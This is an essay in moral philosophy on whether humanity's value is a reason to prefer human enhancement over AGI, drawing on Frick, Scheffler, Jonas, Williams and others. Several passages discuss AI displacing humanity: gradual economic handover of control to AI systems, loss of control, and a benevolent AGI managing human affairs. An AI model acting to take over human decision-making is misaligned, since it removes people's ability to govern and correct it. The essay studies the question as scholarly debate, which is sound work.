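# The value of preserving humanity and its descendants as a reason to prefer human enhancement over AGI

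## The choice between enhancing humans and building AGI

The preservation argument for human enhancement starts from the claim that humanity and the lineages that come from it are worth keeping for their own sake. (A lineage is a line of beings or practices in which each stage comes from the one before and inherits from it, as families and languages do.) People who accept this claim infer that humans have a reason to make themselves more capable instead of building machines that could replace them. The argument applies two older debates, about whether human extinction would be bad and whether people should change their own bodies and brains, to a decision that AI companies and governments now face.

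### The two courses

Human capability growth means making people themselves more able. Education does this, and so do tools that people direct, from the printing press to the search engine. Enhancement is the part of it that changes bodies or brains, and it has several forms:

- Embryo selection lets parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos by genetic scores that predict traits.
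- Germline engineering would produce a child from a cell that carries many of the gene variants that go with high intelligence.
- Adult gene editing would write such variants into the brain cells of living people.
- Brain interfaces would use electrodes to connect brain tissue to a computer, to distant parts of the same brain or to another person's brain.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who publishes as tsvibt, compares ways to greatly increase human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and expects germline engineering to be the one that works. Parents can already buy its mildest form from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that predicts embryos' intelligence and disease risks. In *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, CBS News asks whether the science can support such predictions.

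The other course is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work and can act on its own. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human minds in virtually every field. Both courses add to the intelligence in the world, but they differ in whether humans or machines have it.

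The choice is a current issue in late 2026 because people who build AI have begun to argue publicly about who should steer the world once superintelligence exists. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." The same day, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a San Francisco where many people consider yielding control to a benevolent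 AI one of the better outcomes. She has overheard some people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. The founder of Nucleus sells embryo selection with a slogan, quoted in Italian by TGCOM24's *Embrioni selezionati per quoziente intellettivo?*, that AI is getting smarter and smarter, and now humanity can too.

### Danger, emptiness and preservation

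Someone who prefers enhancement to AGI may have any of three reasons for it, and it is easy to run them together.

One reason to prefer enhancing humans to building AGI is that AGI may kill people or seriously harm them. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Much of the existing advocacy for enhancement rests on this fear. tsvibt argues that people alive today cannot work out how to build AGI that leads to a humane future, so the world needs many people who could. They would be about seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level that would occur naturally in roughly one in a trillion births. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that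 people a step or two beyond Einstein might start to notice and correct their own rationalisations. In these arguments, enhancement is a means to safety, so this reason would no longer apply if somebody found a way to build AGI that was certain to be safe.

Even if AGI harmed no one, a future containing only AI systems might have no moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. If those systems had neither experiences nor interests, nothing could go well or badly for anyone. The sociologist James Hughes (2026) comes close to this worry in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* when he writes that humans are the only creators of value known so far. He rightly leaves open that machines may one day qualify, because whether they have experiences and interests is a question of fact, and good evidence that they feel and flourish would remove the worry.

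The preservation reason differs in kind from the others. It holds that humanity is worth keeping whatever AGI turns out to be like, even if it is safe and conscious. Teslo addresses much of her essay to people who believe this, but she does not settle on why they do. She suggests it may be an old animal attachment to one's own kind, or what parents feel when they look at their children.

Because all three reasons favour the same choice, a person can accept the preservation reason without knowing how much weight it carries on its own. Someone who says "humanity should survive", for example, may be thinking only of the deaths.

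### The peaceful-replacement case

A thought experiment can separate the value of preserving humanity from concerns about safety and welfare. Suppose engineers build AGI systems that are safe, conscious, happier than people have ever been, and kind to people and to each other. Over two or three centuries, couples choose to have fewer and fewer children, each for their own reasons and without pressure or deceit. Everyone who is born lives a long and comfortable life. The last human being dies of old age, in good company, and the machines carry on with their own science, friendships and art. Is anything lost here that would have given people a reason not to build AGI in the first place?

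The case is designed to rule out other reasons against the future it describes. It involves no danger, because nobody dies early or suffers, and no emptiness, because the successors are moral patients with good lives. It also has to exclude some subtler harms. For example, it stipulates that the last generations do not despair at knowing they are the last, because their despair would be a reason against the outcome that had nothing to do with humanity's value. A person who still sees a reason against this future has found the preservation reason, or something very close to it.

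A person who sees no reason to prefer human enhancement over AGI may think that humanity has no special claim to continue. But they may instead count the machines as humanity's descendants, in which case humanity would not end if machines replaced biological humans. Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include such machines.

There is a difficulty on the other side too. People find it hard to believe something just because it is stipulated, so a reader who recoils from the peaceful-replacement case may doubt, at some level, that the machines are conscious or that the decline was free. The recoil would then rest on the emptiness or danger reason. It counts only to the extent that the reader has accepted the terms of the case. Regret is also weaker than a reason to prevent something, since one can be sorry that a thing will end without thinking that anyone ought to have stopped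 it.

According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), if AI did displace humanity, it would be more likely to do so through gradual obsolescence than destruction. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay whose author works at OpenAI, describes how this could happen. If a company's AI systems did research, negotiated contracts and allocated capital better than people could, even people with AI help, human managers would only slow the company down. Competition would then push the owners to hand control to the AI systems. If that happened across the economy, humans would lose their leading role without anyone attacking them.

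People may well survive in that scenario, though, which gives a second version of the case, in which humans live on in comfort but no longer decide where civilisation goes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a comfortable humanity could still have lost control over its future, since others would be setting the goals. Nothing is lost in this version if preserving humanity only means that human beings continue to exist, but if it includes people governing themselves, the loss is large and comes long before any extinction.

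### Final value, reasons and impartiality

Stating the argument exactly takes a few terms from moral philosophy.

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. Happiness has final value if anything does, while money, on most accounts, has none. Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, is final value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Suppose someone makes an atom-for-atom copy of a great novel's handwritten manuscript. If the original is still worth more for its own sake than the copy, the extra value comes from its history, so it is final but not intrinsic.

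In the peaceful-replacement case, the machines have consciousness, happiness and kindness. If humanity's value consists entirely in such internal properties, the machines have it too, and it is hard to see what is lost. A defender could still say that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when an equal could replace it, but that is a separate principle and needs its own defence. If humanity's value depends partly on its history or relations, the machines could match people in every internal respect and still lack that value. Human happiness alone therefore will not support the preservation argument, which seems to need either relational final value or a principle about keeping what already exists.

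A pro tanto reason has real weight but can be outweighed. For example, a promise to have dinner with a friend is a reason to go, but if a neighbour collapses on the doorstep, the reason to help outweighs it. The promise still counts, which is why the friend is owed an explanation. The reason to preserve humanity, if it exists, is presumably also pro tanto, since few people would think humanity worth continuing no matter how much harm that caused to humanity or to others.

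Impartiality requires giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Partiality gives extra weight to those with whom one has a special relationship, as parents do with their children. The preservation argument can take either form. In its impartial form, humanity has a value that any observer would have reason to respect, including a visitor from another planet or an AI system. In its partial form, humans have a reason to favour humanity because it is theirs, and the visitor may have no such reason. Hughes openly takes the partial side. He writes that it does not matter from the universe's point of view whether humans or machines win, and that it only feels right to him that a morality should centre on the forms of consciousness that create morality.

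### The argument

With these terms, the argument has four premises:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. If humanity has final value, people have a pro tanto reason to preserve it.
3. Human enhancement preserves humanity better than building AGI does.
4. Nothing on the other side outweighs this reason.

Therefore people should prefer human enhancement to building AGI.

Premises 1 and 2 provide a reason, premise 3 applies it to the choice between enhancement and AGI, and premise 4 is needed to settle that choice. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth should still accept that even safe and happy AGI has a real downside, which might justify going slower or keeping the change reversible.

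The second premise needs a defence, because some valuable things do not call for preservation. A good party has value for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to make it last for ever. A critic can say the same of humanity, that it was splendid but may end. A defender of the premise has to explain why humanity calls for preservation, as a forest or a language does.

Premise 3 is also open to challenge, because concern for what humans are can count against enhancement too. As Hughes recounts, the bioethicist Nick Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people's values are anchored in who they are, so they should reject radical enhancement. Hughes thinks the danger Agar identified is real but comes from machine minds, which would arrive as strangers, rather than from gradual enhancement, which leaves people embedded in their families and institutions. That may be right about a gene therapy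 or a neural prosthesis, but it is less obvious for someone whose mind has changed beyond recognition.

The premise also compares only two options, and a society could take neither. Leaving people as they are and building no AGI would seem to preserve humanity at least as well as enhancing it. A defender of enhancement therefore needs a further reason to prefer it, such as the good that abler people could do, or the dangers that humanity would otherwise be too weak to meet. A society could also do both. tsvibt wants the enhanced people to steer the creation of AGI, so for him the question is partly which should come first. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) also discusses the worry that amplifying human intelligence would produce more clever people to build dangerous AGI.

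As for the fourth premise, holding back could mean large losses. Even Wang, who objects to a handover, expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, according to TheWrap. A defender of the argument has to weigh what people would lose without that contribution, and anything the machines themselves would have enjoyed.

### Equivalence, further loss and pro-extinctionism

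In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres divided views about extinction by superintelligence into three groups, based on the difference between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, which is the condition that follows. Torres mostly considers a superintelligence that kills everyone, and for part of the discussion assumes that the machine has no moral worth. The peaceful-replacement case changes both assumptions, so some of the verdicts below extend the division beyond Torres's own examples.

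Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. If it does neither, it is not bad, because nobody remains to suffer humanity's absence. The philosopher Jan Narveson used this reasoning to deny that people have any duty to perpetuate the species. Torres, who leans towards this group with some qualifications, considers an example close to the test case, in which a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children and humanity dies out over about 120 years. If its arguments were good and nobody was coerced, equivalence theorists would presumably not object. They would say the same of peaceful replacement. For them, the preservation argument fails at one of its first two premises, which do not concern machines.

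Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue existing, but most of them condemn killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. A peaceful dwindling of the human population would meet his condition, but he could hardly welcome the creation of billions of conscious machines, since his argument would count against that too. Pro-extinctionists concerned about the damage humans do to other species would want to know how much land and energy the machines used.

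Further-loss views hold that being extinct is bad in itself or because of what it rules out, beyond any harm in the process. People who hold these views disagree about peaceful replacement because they disagree about what the loss is. Total utilitarians judge outcomes by the sum of wellbeing. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, but in the test case machine happiness replaces human happiness, so the sum need not fall and might rise. *Eigenism* (2026) points out that if the resources that keep one fragile human alive could support many contented digital minds, the utilitarian sum favours replacing humanity altogether. The paper rejects that conclusion, arguing that mass replication adds little and that the irreplaceable contribution an individual makes to a community matters more.

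Several other losses attributed to human extinction would not occur if machines replaced humans. Some theorists regret that humanity would leave projects unfinished, such as a complete theory of the universe, but the machines could finish them. Others say that humans may be the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons, but this would no longer be true once kind machines existed. The machines could also look after the museums and remember the dead.

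Machines could not continue the human activities themselves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is, in part, to want it to last, and much of what people value is things that humans do together, such as singing, family celebrations and jokes between friends. Machines might have their own celebrations, perhaps better ones. A further-loss theorist who still objects to the peaceful-replacement case must explain why it matters that the human activities continue, when the happiness and knowledge they produced would exist without them.

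## The view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

Even if happiness and knowledge continued without people, humanity would be gone. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the fitting response to this value is to sustain humanity.

### Frick's argument

Frick first considers and rejects a simpler answer, the Argument from Additional Lives, which holds that people should prevent extinction because survival would add a huge number of happy lives. If that were the whole reason, many trillions of people living all at once and then dying out would be no worse than the same number spread over millions of years. Most people who worry about extinction would find that hard to accept. Like total utilitarianism, the argument also gives humans no special place.

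It also relies on the idea that the happiness a person would have is a reason to create that person. Many philosophers deny this because they share what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick compares having children to making promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises so that more will be kept. In the same way, parents have a reason to see that their child is happy, but the child's future happiness was not a reason to have the child. Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", because a change that hurts existing people might no longer count as worse overall if it also creates new people. Frick discusses this objection at some length, but his case for humanity's survival does not depend on defeating it, because that case does not rest on the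 number of happy lives.

His positive argument starts from the assumption that humanity has final value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do. He points to special features of humanity such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and music, science and a sense of history. He then claims that part of responding properly to a thing's final value is being disposed to see that it survives. An art lover who felt nothing on hearing that a museum had burned down would not really value its paintings. So if humanity has final value, people have a pro tanto reason to prevent its extinction.

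Frick adds that the reason is to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to have it "grimly soldier" on. If the next generations would have lives not worth living, he thinks this reason would presumably either no longer apply or be outweighed by the reasons against creating them.

The claim about valuing is the more disputable of the two steps, as the party example suggests. The disposition Frick describes does not suit symphonies or stories either, because they are supposed to end. His argument therefore works only if humanity is more like a language than a story. He could defend this by saying that no stage of humanity's existence looks like a natural ending.

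### Rhinos, jazz and trees

James Lenman raised two difficulties for this kind of view in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), and Frick replies to both. One is that if the value of rhinos is a reason to want rhinos in the future, it is unclear why it is not equally a reason to want more rhinos now, since nobody thinks that admiring rhinos commits people to having as many as the savannah can hold.

Frick replies that people can respond to a thing's value by cherishing, protecting, respecting or savouring it, none of which requires wanting more instances of it. A reason to prolong humanity's existence is therefore not a reason to make humanity larger at any one time.

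Lenman also raises a difficulty about timing. Jazz is a good thing, but nobody regrets that the sixteenth century had none, so why would its absence in some future century be a loss? On Frick's account, valuing jazz disposes people to keep it going once it exists, but not to wish that it had started sooner. Its absence in a future century would be a loss because people would have let something valuable die, which nobody did in the sixteenth century.

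If final value mainly calls for preserving what already exists, humanity's value gives people a reason to preserve humanity, but the value of a civilisation of AGI systems, which does not yet exist, gives them no matching reason to create one. Humanity would have this advantage only until someone built such a civilisation, which would then have final value too and give people a reason to preserve it. This argument also relies on a preference for existing things, which G. A. Cohen defended but not everyone shares.

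Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that the reply about numbers has a gap. Cherishing the Great Sphinx of Giza doesn't commit anyone to building more sphinxes, because the existing one can go on standing. But humans die, so she argues that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. If Frick means that individual humans have final value, people could cherish the humans who exist without creating any more, and humanity would go extinct. If he means that humanity has value beyond that of the people in it, he needs to explain how humanity could continue without new people. Frick has confirmed to her that he does not intend his view to permit extinction.

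He can probably accept the comparison with a forest. He values a form of life and wants to secure its "ongoing instantiation". A form of life exists only in those who live it, much as Welsh exists only because people speak it. Anyone who wants Welsh to survive has to want some children to learn it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. Likewise, wanting humanity to survive means wanting some new people, but it doesn't require wanting the largest possible population.

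One drawback of accepting the comparison is that it gives people a reason to have children for the sake of something other than the children. This is consistent with neutrality, which denies only that a child's own happiness supplies the reason, but it may be unwelcome to anyone who thinks that people should never be created to serve a purpose. It is also unclear who has the reason. In the peaceful-replacement case, no single couple could save humanity by having another baby, so it seems more like a reason for societies to act, perhaps by making it easier to raise children, than a duty for any couple.

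### What has the value

A harder question for Frick is whether machines could carry on the form of life. The features he thinks make humanity special are nearly all capacities, and the machines in the peaceful-replacement case could have all of them. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists in what humans can do, it could continue without humans. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers who write about extinction risk, define "humanity" broadly enough to allow this. Finneron-Burns rules it out by including human bodies in her definition, and suggests that they matter because people feel kinship with their own kind. That may be right, but it replaces a claim about humanity's value with one about whom humans may favor.

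Frick could instead reply that a capacity may explain why something is valuable without being the thing that has the value. A cathedral may be great because of its proportions and light. A second cathedral with the same qualities would also be valuable, but building it would not save the first from demolition. On this reading, the machines would also be valuable, but humanity would still have ended when the last person died.

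The reply works only if the machines are not a continuation of humanity, and Frick leaves open what counts as humanity's survival. He does not think the survival of the species is enough. He imagines humans as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that earlier ones existed. The species survives in this story, but he thinks much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. Machines that knew human history and took up human arts would have the link to the past that those generations lack, though no human ancestors.

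Andreas Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that the right definition of "human" depends on why survival matters. If the aim is to conserve something valuable that already exists, it makes sense to ask how closely future beings resemble present people in mind and body. Computer emulations of human minds, with human psychology and virtual bodies, might then have some claim to count as human, but radically alien descendants would not. Someone who cares more that good values govern the future could accept even very strange descendants, so long as their values had changed for good reasons. When used to defend enhancement, the conservation argument would count against people who had altered themselves beyond recognition as well as against machines.

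A Kantian account of human worth gives weaker support to the argument for preserving humanity. Kant held that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in others, merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant rational nature, roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons, so a machine with that capacity would have the same dignity as a person. Respect for rational beings also seems mainly to concern how to treat those who exist. It rules out killing or deceiving them, but it much less clearly requires that others exist after they die, or that those others be human.

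### Worlds that end after our deaths

Frick assumes that humanity has final value. Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, begins instead with how people would react to its end. His "afterlife" is other people living on after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live out normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks people would be deeply dismayed. Few would be indifferent because they would not be there to see it, or respond by weighing the joy and love that would be lost against the torture and oppression that would stop. Scheffler takes this reaction to show that people care about more than their own experiences or the best overall outcome, and want what they value to last.

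Scheffler also expects many activities to lose their point. Cancer research is one example, because a cure may be a long way off and the value of the research lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Researchers pursue it now even though they know they may die before it succeeds, but they might well stop if they learned that everyone else would die soon after them. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to people than their own, because so much else they care about depends on others surviving.

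The asteroid kills the loved ones a person leaves behind, which is horrifying enough to hide any other reaction. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and will die out without anyone dying early. James describes a world of listlessness and depression, and a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that its people lose interest even in food, sex and art. Scheffler infers that the existence of future people whom nobody alive knows or loves matters more to the living than their own survival and that of their loved ones.

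*Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Avram Hiller, 2023) argues that this inference is a fallacy. In James's world, everyone alive will die and no one will replace them. The two together may be a catastrophe, but that doesn't tell us which is worse. Hiller compares this to crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while the traveller still has the oranges, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. This does not make oranges more valuable than apples, because if the oranges were lost first, losing the apples would be fatal instead.

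The preservation argument can survive this criticism because it needs only the claim that having no successors would be very bad, given that everyone is going to die anyway. It does not have to rank future people above present ones. Hiller grants the claim for the sake of argument but gives reasons to doubt the evidence for it. In the novel, people hoard goods partly because no younger generation will look after them in old age, so some of the breakdown comes from ordinary self-interest. Hiller also reports Susan Wolf's view that people who knew they were the last could still find value in their lives, and Mark Johnston's complaint that Scheffler's picture resembles a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's projects needed a later generation to make them worthwhile, the last generation's projects would not be worthwhile, and humanity will have a last generation sooner or later.

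Artificial successors would change how the infertility case feels. The last people would have someone to look after them. Physicists could expect others to continue their work, and novelists could expect readers. But cancer researchers would have fewer and fewer patients to help, and no one would be raising children.

Some other things Scheffler thinks people want from the future are harder to classify. One is a personal connection with it, so that the world after one's death is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Whether a world of machines would seem like that might depend on how people had lived with them. A woman whose closest friends were machines, for example, could imagine them missing her. On Scheffler's account, traditions exist to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime, and machines could do this too if they came to share those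 values. Machines cannot satisfy the parts of his case in which people value the human practice itself, such as bringing up their own children.

These claims describe what people care about, and someone without the attachments could be unmoved by them. Scheffler says he is not trying to show that the attitudes are rational, though he finds it unclear how anyone could criticise them if they involve no false belief or mistake in reasoning. He later added a claim closer to Frick's. James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that in a 2018 book Scheffler accepts reasons, independent of anyone's attachments, to extend the chain of human generations under conditions in which people can flourish.

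### Jonas's imperative

Hans Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that modern technology had made humanity's survival a moral question for the first time. Older rules such as "love thy neighbour" concerned people who lived at the same time and could deal with one another. Nobody needed a duty to keep the species going because, until modern technology, human actions were too weak to endanger it. The effects of technology spread widely, build on one another and often cannot be reversed, and people's ability to predict them lags behind their ability to cause them. Jonas warned that if people destroy what they depend on, all future generations will be lost too, and he concluded that the survival of the species is more than a matter of prudence for those now alive.

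Jonas's imperative, as Theis (2019) paraphrases it in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, is that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. Jonas could not base this on the rights of future people, because they do not yet exist to claim any and can do nothing in return. He based it on the idea of man, which he thought ought to have a continuing presence in the world. Theis explains that, for Jonas, only metaphysics could justify the step from what exists to what ought to exist.

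Readers who doubt Jonas's metaphysics are likely to see his imperative as a forceful statement that humanity should continue, with little independent support. What the imperative implies about artificial successors also depends on the metaphysics. If humans ought to exist because they can take responsibility for what they do, morally responsible machines might also satisfy it, but they would not if the reason is humanity's place within living nature, to which Jonas often returns.

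Jonas's views are also hard to use in support of enhancement. He says older ethics assumed that human nature was fixed and that people were not something for technology to reshape. Embryo selection and brain interfaces directly undo those assumptions. Since he also thought people should not trust their predictions about powerful technologies, a follower of Jonas might want strong evidence before altering either humanity or its successors.

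### Unfinished projects

Jonathan Bennett (1978) thought of humanity as a story, and wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has taken on long-term endeavours that it has not yet completed. He regarded this as his own preference, not as a principle that others had to accept. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a principle that could give other people a reason to preserve humanity too.

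Knutzen distinguishes two ways in which a human activity can be worth continuing. Some activities have perpetuation-value, which makes it good for them to go on even though they have no goal to complete. Art may be like this. When he visited the Lascaux cave, Picasso reportedly said that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Other activities have progress-value, because they aim at a worthwhile goal that people can get closer to. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so stopping it now would leave something valuable incomplete. Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's view, whose core argument gives each generation no reason to prefer that culture change rather than stay the same.

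Knutzen argues that finishing science would have value beyond the benefits it brings. Even if future discoveries made nobody better off, Knutzen suggests, it would still seem worthwhile for people to find a unified theory of the physical forces or learn how common intelligent life is in the universe. Knutzen concludes that a future can be more meaningful without containing more welfare. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters will reply that such discoveries would be pointless, like a chain of lights arranged in a pattern that nobody ever sees. Knutzen answers that the lights serve no goal that anyone values, whereas people already value understanding nature.

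The choice between humans and machines depends largely on what the project is. If the goal is for someone to understand nature, machines could achieve it, and might do so sooner. Knutzen compares science to a relay race in which every member of the team shares in the win, including runners who died long before the finish. Machines that built on the work of Newton and Darwin could plausibly join that team. Knutzen also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution to humanity's achievements. A critic could say it would also be narcissistic for humanity to care whether humans or machines made the last discovery.

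The case for enhancement is stronger if the goal is for humans to understand nature. A complete theory that only machines could follow would not improve human understanding. Knutzen allows that human minds may be too limited to comprehend everything, and enhancement is one way to raise that limit. It would therefore do more than keep humans from being replaced.

This reason against extinction would not last indefinitely in either case. Knutzen accepts that it would disappear if humanity ever finished its valuable projects and took on no others. Success at science, by humans or machines, would remove part of the case for preserving humanity. Knutzen therefore offers this reason as one of several explanations for why extinction would be bad.

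Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard appeal instead to what we owe past people. On Fanciullo's account of their view, earlier people made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. Letting humanity end would wrong them, because only future people with worthwhile lives can make those sacrifices worth it. Machines probably could not take the place of those future people, since a father who went hungry so that his grandchildren could eat was not doing it for AI systems. But his grandchildren did eat, and his sacrifice would not obviously have been wasted if the family line ended centuries later. Knutzen is sceptical that such debts to the dead can serve a similar purpose, and the goal of finishing humanity's work does not depend on them.

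### Humanity's value against welfare

Fanciullo objects to any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of the people who would live. He asks how much additional value it has. He expects most defenders of humanity's value to agree that extinction would be better than an indefinite future in which every life is just barely not worth living. If every life were just barely worth living, they would say that survival was better. If the lives worth living were then changed, one at a time, into lives not worth living, survival must at some point stop being better than extinction, and Fanciullo asks where that point is.

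If only welfare counts, survival becomes worse than extinction as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones. A defender of humanity's value could say that survival stops being better at that same point. Fanciullo argues that the additional value would then be tiny, because a single life going from barely worth living to barely not worth living would be enough to cancel it. The defender could instead put the change later in the series, after more lives have become bad, but then any particular place seems arbitrary.

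Fanciullo considers the reply that the two outcomes have no precise ranking. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet they were not exactly equal either, because one more physics paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Survival and extinction might be related in the same way across part of the series. But survival must become definitely worse somewhere, and the defender has no principled way to say where. Fanciullo concedes that this does not refute the view, since there could be a fact about how much humanity is worth that nobody knows how to find. He still thinks the difficulty should make people suspicious of the view, given that a simpler one is available.

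The arbitrariness is a weaker objection than it first appears. People who value both honesty and kindness cannot say exactly how much hurt would justify a lie, yet few conclude that either has no value. The claim that humanity's value would be tiny is more damaging, but it depends on happy lives already counting as a reason for survival. If adding happy lives is neutral, as Frick is inclined to think, then welfare alone gives no reason to prefer a happy human future to extinction, and the reason has to come from the value of humanity.

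Fanciullo's series also compares human survival only with a world in which nobody is left, whereas in the peaceful-replacement case someone flourishes either way. If total welfare were the same with humans as with machines, even a small additional value in humanity's survival could settle the choice in its favour. If the machines would be much happier, a defender of this view would have to say how much happiness humanity's survival is worth, which none of these arguments establishes.

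## The view that humans may favour their own kind

On the partial version of the preservation argument, humans may favour their own species, much as most parents favour their own children without believing that those children matter more than other people's. Its defenders can care a great deal whether humanity continues without being able to say how much it is worth to the universe, and they need not show that human lives are worth more than happier machine lives. One objection is that favouring one's species may be no better than favouring one's race.

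### Williams on importance

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends this kind of partiality in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins with the old idea that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance humanists thought this importance was great. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall mattered to God. People who feel crushed by the size of the universe make the same assumption, because they think human life has failed a test of cosmic significance. Williams replies that there is no such test. If the universe has no point of view, human activities can matter only from someone's point of view, and they matter from ours.

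Williams thinks that putting humans ahead of other creatures need only express the fact that humans matter more to us. In his view, some critics are plainly mistaken when they say that anyone with this preference is covertly claiming that humans matter more in absolute terms.

Other critics say that "she's one of us" is no reason to favour someone, and that racists could say the same. Williams replies that few racists have in fact treated race as a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep them in power. People who rush to a burning building because human beings are trapped inside need no such pretext, though they could point out that humans have languages and literature.

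A critic might say that rationality or self-awareness is a better reason for saving people than their being human. Williams asks why these properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we prize them, then being human should count too, since we also prize human beings. If they count because the world is better with rational creatures in it, the critic is again appealing to cosmic importance.

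But an impartial ethics does not have to rest on the authority of the universe. The utilitarian Peter Singer starts from something most people already accept, that suffering is bad, and asks them to apply it consistently. Williams replies that anyone who felt every creature's suffering as vividly as their own would find it an unendurable nightmare and would annihilate the planet if they could. But his imagined observer only wants less suffering. An observer who also felt every creature's joy might want the planet to continue, and might want to fill it with happy machines.

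In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against several complaints by Julian Savulescu. One is that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with motives they already have. Even if internalism is true, it would be a problem for the preservation argument. An engineer who felt no loyalty to humanity, and had no other motive that led to such loyalty, would have no reason of this kind to refuse to build humanity's replacement.

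### The benevolent managers

Williams ends with a science-fiction case in which kind and reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable, so they propose to manage human affairs and painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some other peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians probably among the collaborators.

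The resisters would appeal to species loyalty. Williams compares them to Basques who defend their identity against assimilation. "Basque" is not a moral term, but loyalty to one's people is a moral idea that outsiders can understand even if they reject it. He thinks people already act on species loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration because she is human. They seldom have to put it into words, because no other creature on earth could reply by appealing to loyalty to its own species.

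The collaborators could appeal to principles that humans and aliens share. Those principles might recommend only that the two species live apart in peace, but if the species lived together, humans might have to give up their prejudices. Williams then supposes that the aliens, after careful study, decide that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe would be better without humans. The collaborators might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was another prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

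A benevolent AGI that ran the world for everyone's good would be much like these managers, and species loyalty would give people a reason to object even if the AGI governed better than they could. Their position would be easier in one way than that of the humans in Williams's story, because AGI will exist only if people build it. They could resist by declining to build it, whereas the humans in the story would have to fight aliens who arrive uninvited and have lives of their own.

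AI systems also learn from human writing, so they might understand human loyalties better than aliens would, and perhaps share some. An AGI that was fond of human peculiarities might leave them alone, which would remove much of what the resisters fear, although people would then keep their customs only because the AGI let them.

One could answer Williams's closing question either way. He shows that species loyalty makes sense as a moral idea, but accepts that people can still argue about its merits, and knows that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. Belonging to a group does not settle whether to take its side, since someone whose country is committing an injustice may be right to side with foreigners against it.

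### Family and kind

Nina Panickssery makes a similar case about AI in *Why I am not a successionist*. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial successors to replace humanity. She concedes that a definition of value on which only biological humans count would be hard to justify. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says is biologically hardwired. She also prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

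Her preference allows a lot of change. She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses what follows, as in human evolution. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on and endorse every step.

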